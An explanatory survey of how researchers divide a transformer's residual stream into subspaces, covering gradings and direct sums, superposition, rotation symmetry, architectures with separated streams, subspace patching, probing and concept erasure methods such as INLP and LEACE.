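# Dividing a transformer's residual stream into subspaces: graded and block-structured decompositions and the evidence for them

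## The residual stream and what it means to split it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Since a model's working state for a token passes through this one vector, researchers have tried to divide it into parts with separate jobs, such as one for grammar and another for facts about the person under discussion. Some build the division into the model before training, while others look for one in an ordinary trained model. In both cases, "divide" can refer to several different mathematical structures.

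### How the layers share one vector

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then makes two updates. A group of attention heads, working side by side, brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. After that a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a layer as two additions:

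h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus every update so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

The description of this vector as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers exchange information by writing to the stream and reading from it, both through matrix multiplication, and the stream does no processing of its own. An attention head's matrices are narrow, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide, so the head reads from one small subspace and writes to another. Two heads that write to non-overlapping subspaces can use the same vector without interfering with each other. Whatever a head writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues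 saw hints of this in some neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights.

All this makes separate blocks possible, but the same paper also gives a reason to expect crowding. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model there are about 100 neurons per stream dimension in earlier layers and about as many in later ones. The embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the space, so most dimensions are free for the layers in between, but those layers produce far more signals than the space can keep separate.

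People often describe the stream as "linear", but John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* asks what it is linear with respect to. The stream is a sum of updates, but if a researcher adds a vector v at layer 10, layers 11 to 20 compute different updates, so the stream at layer 20 does not simply shift by v or by any simple function of v. The layers' activation functions and normalisation steps are non-linear, and attention also draws on other tokens. Hewitt points out that a network with no residual connections is a "linear combination" of its layers in the same weak sense, with weight one on the most recent layer and zero on the rest. He does not deny that adding vectors to the stream often works, but he argues that such methods have to rely on their empirical results because the architecture gives no guarantee in advance. The same applies to methods that edit one block of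 the stream and leave the others alone, since an edit confined to one block at one layer can still change the other blocks at later layers, and researchers have to run the rest of the model to find its effects.

### Subspaces, direct sums and gradings

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each. For example, the multiples of (1,1,0) form a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space. The orthogonal projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace closest to that vector. Projecting onto this line replaces the first two entries with their average and the third with zero, so (3,1,2) projects to (2,2,0). The remainder, (1,−1,2), is perpendicular to the line. In general, if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, and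 I − P gives the remainder.

A direct sum divides a space into subspaces, here called blocks, so that every vector can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one part from each block. The dimensions of the blocks add up to the dimension of the whole space. The blocks need not be perpendicular. For example, the line through (1,1,0) and the plane perpendicular to it form a direct sum, which splits (3,1,2) into (2,2,0) and (1,−1,2). If the same line is paired with the plane of vectors whose second entry is zero, (3,1,2) splits into (1,1,0) and (2,0,2), so the vector's part on the line changes even though the line does not. A vector's part in a block is therefore defined only if the other blocks are also fixed or the remainder is required to be perpendicular to the block.

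A grading is a direct sum whose blocks carry labels, called grades. *Graded Transformers* (Shaska, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A vector that lies in one block is homogeneous, and its degree is that block's grade. A linear map preserves the grading if it sends each block into the block with the same grade. A linear map is homogeneous of degree d if it sends each block of grade j into the block of grade j + d.

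These definitions determine which parts of a weight matrix must be zero. If a stream has three blocks, graded 0, 1 and 2, any matrix acting on it divides into nine block maps, one for each pair of source and destination. A grade-preserving matrix has at most three non-zero block maps, the ones from each block to itself. A matrix of degree 1 has at most two, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and sends everything in block 2 to zero. The residual connection carries the old vector forward unchanged, which is a degree-0 operation, so a layer whose update raises the grade by one still passes on the original content. Shaska also proposes a transformer in which each coordinate is a block and its grade is a number that scales it. In most attempts to find blocks in language models, each block has many dimensions, and the labels name a kind of information.

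Three other structures resemble a grading but support weaker claims. One is an unlabelled partition, which is a direct sum without grades. Its blocks can be renumbered without changing the structure, and it gives no basis for predicting which block maps should vanish.

Nested subspaces sit one inside another. The standard example comes from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. The top ten directions lie inside the top hundred, and those lie inside the top thousand. Subtracting each subspace from the next larger one produces a direct sum, but the analyst chooses where to cut. Guda (2026) splits the stream into four mutually perpendicular parts that add up exactly to the original vector, ordered by variance after setting aside the direction of the predicted token. These parts form a direct sum, but Guda describes them as measurement bins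 that divide a continuum with no boundaries at the cuts.

The last lookalike is a plain sum of full-width vectors. The stream is already one, because it adds up every layer's updates, and you can't recover the separate updates from the total alone. For example, (4,2,2) could be (3,3,0) plus (1,−1,2), or many other pairs. Some architectures with two streams raise the same issue. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes one, the Dual-Stream Transformer, in which attention updates one stream, the feed-forward layers update the other, and the model reads out from their combination. Two vectors of width d kept side by side form a direct sum of dimension 2d, but once a model adds them, a layer that receives only the total no longer has two blocks to read from.

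### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space can be split into a direct sum of at most d blocks. Language models appear to represent far more than d distinct properties of text, which researchers call features. The superposition hypothesis is that the model fits them in by using directions that are not all perpendicular, and that the resulting interference is tolerable because only a few features are active at any moment.

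Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They generated artificial inputs with five features of unequal importance, each zero with a set probability, and trained a network to compress the input into two dimensions and reconstruct it. When the features were never zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were mostly zero, it stored more of them, no longer all at right angles. Storing more than two required a non-linear step at the output, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small false readings. A linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however often the features were zero.

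*Math for AI safety* (2026) arranges five unit feature vectors in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading off one of them gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the other feature.

A division of the stream therefore cannot give each feature its own block. Each block has to hold a family of features. Those features can still be in superposition, but perpendicular blocks would stop one family from interfering with another. There is some evidence that models do not keep families apart in this way. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features so that they share information, rather than pushing important features towards right angles. Its evidence covers a fairly small set of semantic features that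 have human ratings for comparison. If this holds more widely, putting related features in different perpendicular blocks would break up a relation the model encodes.

Superposition is popular, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons in these models do respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but this can also happen when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

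### Rotating the stream and the weights together

Rotating the residual stream of an ordinary transformer doesn't change the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match, and this symmetry bears on every claim about blocks. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles), we can replace every stream vector x with Qx, every matrix W_in that reads from the stream with W_inQᵀ, and every matrix W_out that writes to it with QW_out. The reading matrix then computes W_inQᵀQx = W_in x, so the computation inside the layer is unchanged, and the layer's update is rotated in the same way as the stream. Embeddings count as writing and the unembedding counts as reading, so the final scores are identical. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, emphasises that the rotation has to apply to all the matrices that touch the stream, across all layers at once,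 because their outputs are added together.

Before each layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which Q does not change, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that the rotated network is equivalent to the original. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace Q, but RMSNorm limits the choice to rotations and reflections, apart from a uniform rescaling.

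Many RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. This step depends on the choice of coordinates, but the next reading matrix can absorb it. LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which gives an equivalent RMSNorm network that can be rotated. They used the symmetry to prune models by rotating them onto their principal components and deleting the least important ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had no examples for.

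*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared independently trained transformers, from a two-layer model up to the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70m, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation. One matrix, fitted on a single batch of activations, was enough to map feature directions from one model to another. These are small models, and the result may not extend to large ones.

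So a statement like "coordinates 1 to 256 carry grammar" describes one copy of a model. A rotated twin computes the same function with the same information spread over all its coordinates. The block itself survives: rotation moves it from V to QV, and its dimension, its angles to other blocks and the set of weights that ignore it all stay as they were. A claim about "natural" blocks has to rest on facts of this kind. And since the architecture favours no orientation, the reason for preferring one division over another has to come from what training put into the weights and activations. (Theorems about which changes of coordinates preserve a given set of blocks make this more exact.)

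In trained models, some coordinates of the stream behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values. To avoid setting an arbitrary threshold, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the entries of a stream vector should follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the vectors.

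Experiments by Elhage and colleagues suggest that the outliers come from Adam, the usual training algorithm, though the researchers did not consider this settled. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each stored weight, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. The forward computation was not the cause, since rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike left the outliers in place. The researchers then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

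Later papers disagree about whether the outliers serve a function. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that their size is a by-product of Adam and not functionally necessary, including experiments in which models trained with plain gradient descent developed them to a far lesser degree. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they rescale the other coordinates through the normalisation step, and that models trained with Adam can work with much smaller values if the architecture provides another way to rescale. On both accounts the outliers depend on the training recipe, and recipes are changing. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a different optimizer, Muon, with changes to the normalisation and embedding to prevent outliers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among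 the large models whose developers have adopted Muon. Findings about special coordinates in Adam-trained models may not apply to these models. Even where outliers do occur, a few dozen coordinates with large values do not divide the stream into parts with different functions.

### Swapping one block between inputs

The basic experiment on a block is subspace patching, also called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the part of the stream that lies in the block from one run over the corresponding part in the other, and lets the second run finish.

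Take the line through (1,1,0) again as the block. At some layer and token, the input under study produces (3,1,2), which splits into a block part (2,2,0) and a remainder (1,−1,2). The other input produces (5,1,0) at the same place, and its block part is (3,3,0). The patch keeps the remainder and swaps the block part:

(3,3,0) + (1,−1,2) = (4,2,2)

The remaining layers then run on (4,2,2). For a stream vector x and a donor vector y, the patched vector is (I − P)x + Py.

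A patch succeeds if it produces the output predicted beforehand. Suppose the hypothesis is that the block carries grammatical number. The input under study has a singular subject, so the model would continue with "is", and the donor has a plural subject. If the hypothesis is right, the patched run should continue with "are" and otherwise behave as before. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of patches that give the predicted output over many such pairs. The block is known in advance in the toy example, but in a real model the researcher has to find it, for example by training a rotation that lines it up with a chosen set of coordinates.

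The result of the patch also depends on the choice of remainder. In the slanted division from earlier, the other block is the plane of vectors whose second entry is zero, so (3,1,2) and (5,1,0) have the same block part, (1,1,0). The patch would change nothing, and the experimenter would conclude that the block has no effect.

### What the evidence has to show

A block is a functional unit if it carries one kind of information, the model uses it for an identifiable job, and it keeps that role across inputs. Five questions test for this, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

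1. Is the information there? The usual test is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations. Given only the block's part of the stream, it should succeed. Under superposition it may succeed partly by picking up a neighbouring feature, like the extra 0.31 in the pentagon.

2. Is it absent elsewhere? The same kind of probe should fail on the remainder. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction in the stream can steer a model towards or away from declining a request. That does not make it the only place where the model represents refusal.

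3. Does the model use it? A probe can detect information that no later layer acts on. Patching tests use directly, because it changes the block and observes the output.

4. Does the block keep its role across inputs? A subspace found on short sentences of one pattern should do the same work in long ones, on other topics and with other wording. Otherwise it may reflect the test sentences more than the model.

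5. Do the weights respect the boundary? If the blocks are real divisions in the computation, many of the block maps between them should be zero or close to it. Attention heads could meet this standard fairly easily, since each reads and writes only a small subspace. Feed-forward layers are harder, because their matrices are usually wide enough to read every direction in the stream.

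## Training language models with separate streams

The most direct way to divide a residual stream is to train a model whose layers can't write across the boundaries between blocks. The designer then knows where the blocks are, but still has to find out how much the division worsens the model's predictions and whether each block develops a distinct function.

### One address for every module

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) gave every attention head and feed-forward layer its own coordinates in the residual stream. Each module appends its output instead of adding it to what is already there, so no later write can overlap it. Each module also reads only a few of the stored variables, and training selects which ones.

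In their smallest example, the stream starts with two variables, the token and its position, each taking up 10 coordinates. Two attention heads append one variable each, bringing the total to 40 coordinates. The first head copies the previous token. The second attends to a position where that copy matches the current letter, and copies the number there. After training, every choice in the model is discrete, so a script can convert the whole model into an equivalent Python program.

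*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) uses the same append-only design under the name "disentangled transformer". The design's drawback is that the stream widens with every layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, where each head writes 128 numbers, would need about 131,000 coordinates for attention alone.

Friedman and colleagues' programs passed 99% accuracy on five of seven small algorithmic tasks, but on the hardest settings they trailed ordinary transformers by more than 50%. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that even high scores can overstate how well the programs work, because they measure correct tokens rather than complete answers. On ranking tokens by frequency, the best program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. Accuracy can also fall sharply when the model's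 choices are made discrete. One addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right during training, while its choices were still soft mixtures, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2% right.

Lee and colleagues traced one ranking error through the code. A head correctly counted four 4s in the input, and the block held that count in readable form. But the final classifier weighted the count so that a second 4 outscored the right answer, which was 3.

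### Two streams with different writers

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, give the full design of the two-stream model mentioned earlier. The token stream, x_t, which attention updates, starts as the token's embedding. The context stream, x_e, which the feed-forward layers update, starts at zero. With N for normalisation, each layer computes:

x_t′ = x_t + Attn(N(x_t + x_e), N(x_t))

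x_e′ = x_e + FFN(N(x_t′ + x_e))

The model computes attention weights from the sum of the streams, but the content that attention moves comes from the token stream alone. The context stream can therefore influence the token stream only by changing the attention weights.

Both streams span the full width, so the only direct sum within that width is the division into head channels. With a width of 512 and 8 heads, each channel has 64 coordinates.

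The normalisation step respects these channels. Ordinary LayerNorm computes one mean and one standard deviation for the whole vector, so a large value in one channel rescales all the others. Kerce and Fox normalise each channel h by itself:

N(x)_h = γ_h (x_h − μ_h) / σ_h + β_h

Here μ_h and σ_h are the mean and standard deviation of that channel's entries, and γ_h and β_h are learned. As a side effect, the model loses most of the rotation symmetry of an ordinary transformer, since a rotation that mixes channels generally changes the output.

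Whether the channels stay separate depends on the weight matrices that process them. Kerce and Fox compare four kinds, which they call mixing schemes:

| Scheme | Map from a channel to itself | Map to another channel | Parameters (width 512, 8 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unchanged | Zero | 0 |
| Independent | Any matrix | Zero | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | One number times the channel | One number times the channel | 64 |
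| Dense | Any matrix | Any matrix | 262,144 |

Suppose two heads hold (1,2) and (3,0). Kronecker mixing with weights 1 and 0.5 gives the first head (1,2) + 0.5 × (3,0) = (2.5,2). Its 64 numbers only scale whole channels, so it cannot reproduce the arbitrary matrices of the independent scheme. This contradicts Kerce and Fox's presentation of the schemes as a hierarchy in which each one can express whatever the previous one can. Kronecker mixing opens every path between channels, but each path is a single number that a researcher can inspect.

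Kerce and Fox trained small models, of about 29 million parameters, on grade-school teaching material and measured validation loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct next token. The model with dense mixing throughout had a loss of 2.42. Kronecker mixing in the attention layers raised the loss by 2.5%, to 2.48, and independent mixing there raised it by 3.3%. Both of those models kept dense feed-forward layers, where the channels could mix freely. Using independent mixing in the feed-forward layers as well raised the loss to 2.62, which is 7.9% above the dense model, so more than half of the increase from full separation came from the feed-forward layers.

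These percentages exclude any increase in loss from having two streams, because the dense baseline also has two. In a separate comparison, a model with merged streams reached a loss of 2.58. Keeping the streams separate gave 2.67, and freezing the token stream at the original embeddings gave 2.66, so separating the streams raises the loss by about a further 3%.

Percentages of loss also make the differences look small, because loss is a logarithm. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is more intuitive because it roughly equals the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. An increase in loss from 2.42 to 2.62 raises perplexity by about 22%.

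The figures are not very reliable. The main text describes a model with 23 million parameters and 6 heads, but the appendix describes one with 29 million parameters and 8 heads. With the same mixing scheme, vocabulary size and number of training passes, the loss was 2.48 in one experiment and between 2.80 and 2.86 in another, which varied the number of heads. That unexplained gap is five or six times the reported increase in loss from Kronecker mixing.

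Some evidence suggests that separate channels encourage heads to specialise. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attends most strongly to the phrase a pronoun refers to. With independent attention mixing, one head did so in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the dense model.

### What removing a stream can show

To test whether the two streams have different functions, Kerce and Fox removed or corrupted one at a time in a trained model with a loss of 2.85. Zeroing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and zeroing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens raised the loss by 28%, an increase nearly a quarter smaller than the one from zeroing it. The paper's text describes random embeddings as more harmful than zeroing, which contradicts its reported numbers.

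Kerce and Fox take the gap between 36% and 9.5% as confirmation that the streams have separate functions, but the architecture would produce a gap like this almost regardless of what the model learned. The token stream starts with the only copy of the input, and attention can move only what is in that stream. Zeroing it from the first layer onwards would leave the model without input, though Kerce and Fox don't specify the layer. The result shows that the model depends on its input and the output of its attention layers, as any transformer does.

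Kerce and Fox do not report a comparison with an ordinary transformer, which would make the test more telling. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher can keep one running total of the embedding and attention updates and another of the feed-forward updates, then subtract either total just before the model makes its prediction. If that did as much damage as zeroing the matching stream at the same point in the two-stream model, training with two streams would have added no functional separation.

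Ablation is more informative when the architecture does not decide in advance what each stream is for. Hyper-connections are a design of this kind. They give each token n parallel streams, stored as the rows of a matrix x, and each layer F updates them through learned weights:

x′ = H_res x + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x)

H_pre sets how much the layer reads from each stream, H_res mixes the existing streams, and H_post distributes the layer's output among them. In a common variant, the entries of H_res are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1, so mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged.

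In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four such streams. They zeroed two streams at a layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this undid. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid most of the change (81% and 75%), which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, even though the contents of the two looked similar on a standard measure.

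Restoring one stream of a pair is the same as zeroing only the other, so the high percentages mean that losing one stream did much less harm than losing both. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which the model needed both streams to recover, so the four streams in this model did not develop separate functions.

### A second stream with no assigned job

The most detailed evidence on what a learned stream stores comes from diffusion language models. These models predict many masked tokens at once from the visible ones, instead of writing from left to right. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues, 2026) adds hyper-connection streams to a diffusion model with 337 million parameters.

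In this case, two streams reduced the model's perplexity by 5.7% compared with an ordinary residual stream, while a single stream with learned update strengths reduced it by 2.5%. A third or fourth stream reduced it by only about 0.5% more. Two streams also reduced perplexity by an average of 5.1% on four other text collections, and by 3.5% in a model with a billion parameters. Left-to-right models trained for comparison improved by about 3% with two streams and 6% with four.

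These gains are compatible with the drop in performance that Kerce and Fox measured. Their design removes connections that an ordinary transformer has, whereas hyper-connections add another full-width vector, which the model learns how to use during training.

The model developed separate routes for masked and visible tokens, although no rule in the training required it to handle them differently. Alimaskina and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights that control reading with averages. Using one average for all tokens raised the loss by 0.949. Using separate averages for masked and visible tokens raised it by only 0.041, and swapping those two averages raised it by 1.811. The choice of which stream to write to followed the same pattern. How strongly each token writes depended more on the individual token, and using separate averages there still raised the loss by 0.200.

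The researchers then trained a new model with one fixed set of routes for masked tokens and another for visible ones, keeping only the write strength adjustable for each token. This model achieved half of the gain from the second stream. So the distinction between masked and visible tokens is a useful design rule, but it does not account for everything the second stream does.

Alimaskina and colleagues tested what the streams hold by replacing their contents. In the middle layers, the model mostly reads from and writes to one stream, which they call the evolving stream. The other, the preserved stream, accounts for about 6% of the reading and 3% of the writing. At the ninth of 16 blocks of layers, they overwrote each token's preserved stream with the version it had after the first block, and the loss rose by less than 0.01. Swapping preserved streams between tokens of the same kind raised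 the loss more, by 0.08 for masked tokens and 0.37 for visible ones. The preserved stream evidently holds information from early in the network that is specific to each token.

The evolving stream at masked positions collects information from the visible tokens. The researchers hid a visible token that a prediction depended on, then restored only the evolving stream at the position of the prediction. Restoring it at the second block undid 6% of the damage to the prediction, and restoring it at the ninth undid 89%. They chose the 179 token pairs in this test because the model's prediction was correct and the hidden token mattered a lot, so the figures may not be typical.

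In the late layers, the model starts reading the preserved stream again. After the thirteenth block, copying the preserved stream over the evolving one at visible positions raised the loss by 0.010, while copying the evolving stream over the preserved one raised it by 0.148. At masked positions, the model needed both streams.

These experiments provide stronger evidence than zeroing because most of them insert states the model produced itself, so a change in the loss can be tied to particular content. They identify a role for the second stream, but it is a stage of processing (keeping an early version for later) rather than a subject such as grammar. This role also depends on how the model was trained. The billion-parameter diffusion model showed the same sequence with the two streams' roles swapped, and its collected evidence was available in both streams. The two-stream left-to-right model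 kept reading both streams throughout the middle layers.

### Labelled parts in an 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, attached human-readable labels to parts of a much larger model, Steerling-8B. It is also a diffusion model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The division applies only to the final vector h, just before the unembedding:

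h = k + u + r

The first term, k, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and r is the remainder. All three terms have the full width of the stream. The labelled concepts alone far outnumber the few thousand dimensions of a model this size, so the concept directions overlap and the decomposition is not a direct sum.

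Since the unembedding is linear, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from k, u and r. But r is defined as whatever k and u leave over, so in normal use the three terms add back up to h, and the model predicts from the same vector it would have used without the split. Any real role for the concepts therefore has to come from training. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to predict the concept labels, penalised correlation between k and u, and randomly dropped r so that the model could not rely on it too much.

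After a second stage of training, k and u together accounted for 88% of the size of the score contributions. But this figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so it does not show how much of the output a person could interpret. The separation between k and u was also unstable. The researchers' measure of overlap, where lower is better, rose sharply in the last third of the first training stage, to a peak of about 2.7. The second stage lowered it to 1.5, and instruction tuning raised it to 2.9.

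Madsen and colleagues also tested whether adding a labelled concept's vector to the model's hidden states would make it write about that concept. After the first stage of training, this steering brought out the concept more strongly than a written prompt did, but it made the text worse. On a combined score for concept and quality, steering reached 1.02 and prompting 1.16. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that the model had never encountered such additions in training, so they included some in the second stage. The steering score then rose to 1.15, about the same as the earlier score for prompting.

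It is hard to isolate how much the concept layer reduces general ability, because there is no matched 8-billion-parameter model without it. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller matched pairs, and they describe the effect on the scaling curves as a small, fixed offset. They also tried removing the remainder r. The concepts then accounted for 100% of every score by construction, but the model lost enough capability that they kept r.

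## Locating a property with probes and erasure

Ordinary language models don't come with marked blocks, so researchers have to look for them after training. The oldest approach starts with a property that has known labels, such as part of speech, and looks for the directions that encode it. Probing finds directions that predict the property, and erasure removes directions until a probe can no longer predict it.

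### From a probe to a subspace

A linear probe has one weight vector for each class. It takes the dot product of each weight vector with the activation, adds a constant for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. The activation affects which of two classes scores higher only through its dot product with the difference between their weight vectors. These differences span the probe's subspace, and moving the activation perpendicular to it doesn't change any prediction. With k classes the subspace has at most k − 1 dimensions, so a probe for singular versus plural gives a line.

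A researcher can shrink the subspace by making the probe compress the activation to r numbers before it scores the classes. A sensible r is the smallest that keeps held-out accuracy near its maximum. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for 45 part-of-speech tags on ELMo, a recurrent language model. Cutting the probe to 10 dimensions lowered its accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.0%.

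A probe can predict parts of speech in new sentences even if the model does not encode them, because most of the words also occur in the training sentences and the probe can memorise each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe can solve the task only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

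The linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the real tags, at 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The 10-dimensional linear probe was more selective than either, at 33.0 points. Training on fewer sentences also made part-of-speech probes more selective, but it sharply reduced accuracy at finding which word each word depends on.

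A probe can score well on a control task without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right, even though the paper's other tests ranked it the most selective. The paper suggests that the activations already contain what the control task needs, such as the word's identity.

A control task also has to preserve the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a ranking score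 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Early searches for a syntax subspace

Part of speech belongs to a single word, but syntax also relates words to each other. A dependency tree links each word to the one it depends on. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", a single link joins "cat" and "moves", although four words stand between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a subspace in which distances between word vectors match distances in this tree. Their structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that for every pair of words in a sentence

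‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where h_i and h_j are the two words' activations. The rows of B span the subspace. To recover a tree, the researchers connected all the words using the shortest predicted distances.

On news text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from BERT-large, a 2018 transformer that predicts masked words. Joining each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%, and a probe on an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word vectors recovered 59.8%. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with the model's 1,024.

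Later tests suggest that this subspace carries more than syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, probes trained on normal text were less accurate on grammatical nonsense sentences, and one type of probe lost an average of 15.4 percentage points. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes tended to link words that stood close together. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 at a distance of three words. For very deeply nested words, the probes did no better than raw distances between activations. They still beat simple baselines overall, and the predictability of the words had little effect on their performance.

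In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) asked whether syntax and word meaning occupy different dimensions of BERT-large. Any matrix B factors into a rotation, a scaling of each coordinate and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't affect distances, so they dropped it and trained one rotation shared by several tasks, with separate scaling factors for each task. A scaling factor near zero means that the task doesn't use that coordinate, so they could count the coordinates that two tasks shared.

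At layer 16, the probe used 126 dimensions to predict distances in the dependency tree and 131 to predict distances in WordNet, a database that places "dog" below "animal". The two sets had no dimensions in common, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 16. The probe used 70 dimensions to predict a word's position in the sentence, 23 of which it also used for syntax. The separation between syntax and WordNet was weaker in the first layer and almost disappeared in the last.

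The method can't detect every kind of overlap. All tasks use the same rotated coordinates, so two subspaces either share a coordinate or are perpendicular along it, and they can't meet at an intermediate angle such as 45°. This restriction reduced the fit only slightly. Training all the tasks together lowered the correlation between predicted and true distances from 0.842 to 0.832 for syntax and from 0.803 to 0.792 for WordNet. Limisiewicz and Mareček limit their claim to these two kinds of tree and do not rule out other links between syntax and vocabulary.

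### Erasing a property

To test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers remove it and run the rest of the model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for the removal step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which all its weight vectors are perpendicular. The classifier's scores are now the same for every input.
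3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each predict the property. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender associations from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

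INLP removes more dimensions than necessary. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the class averages in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that for gender, mean projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works. It proves that linear predictors can learn nothing useful about a property exactly when every class has the same average activation. Many projections achieve this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average:

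r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the class labels after whitening.

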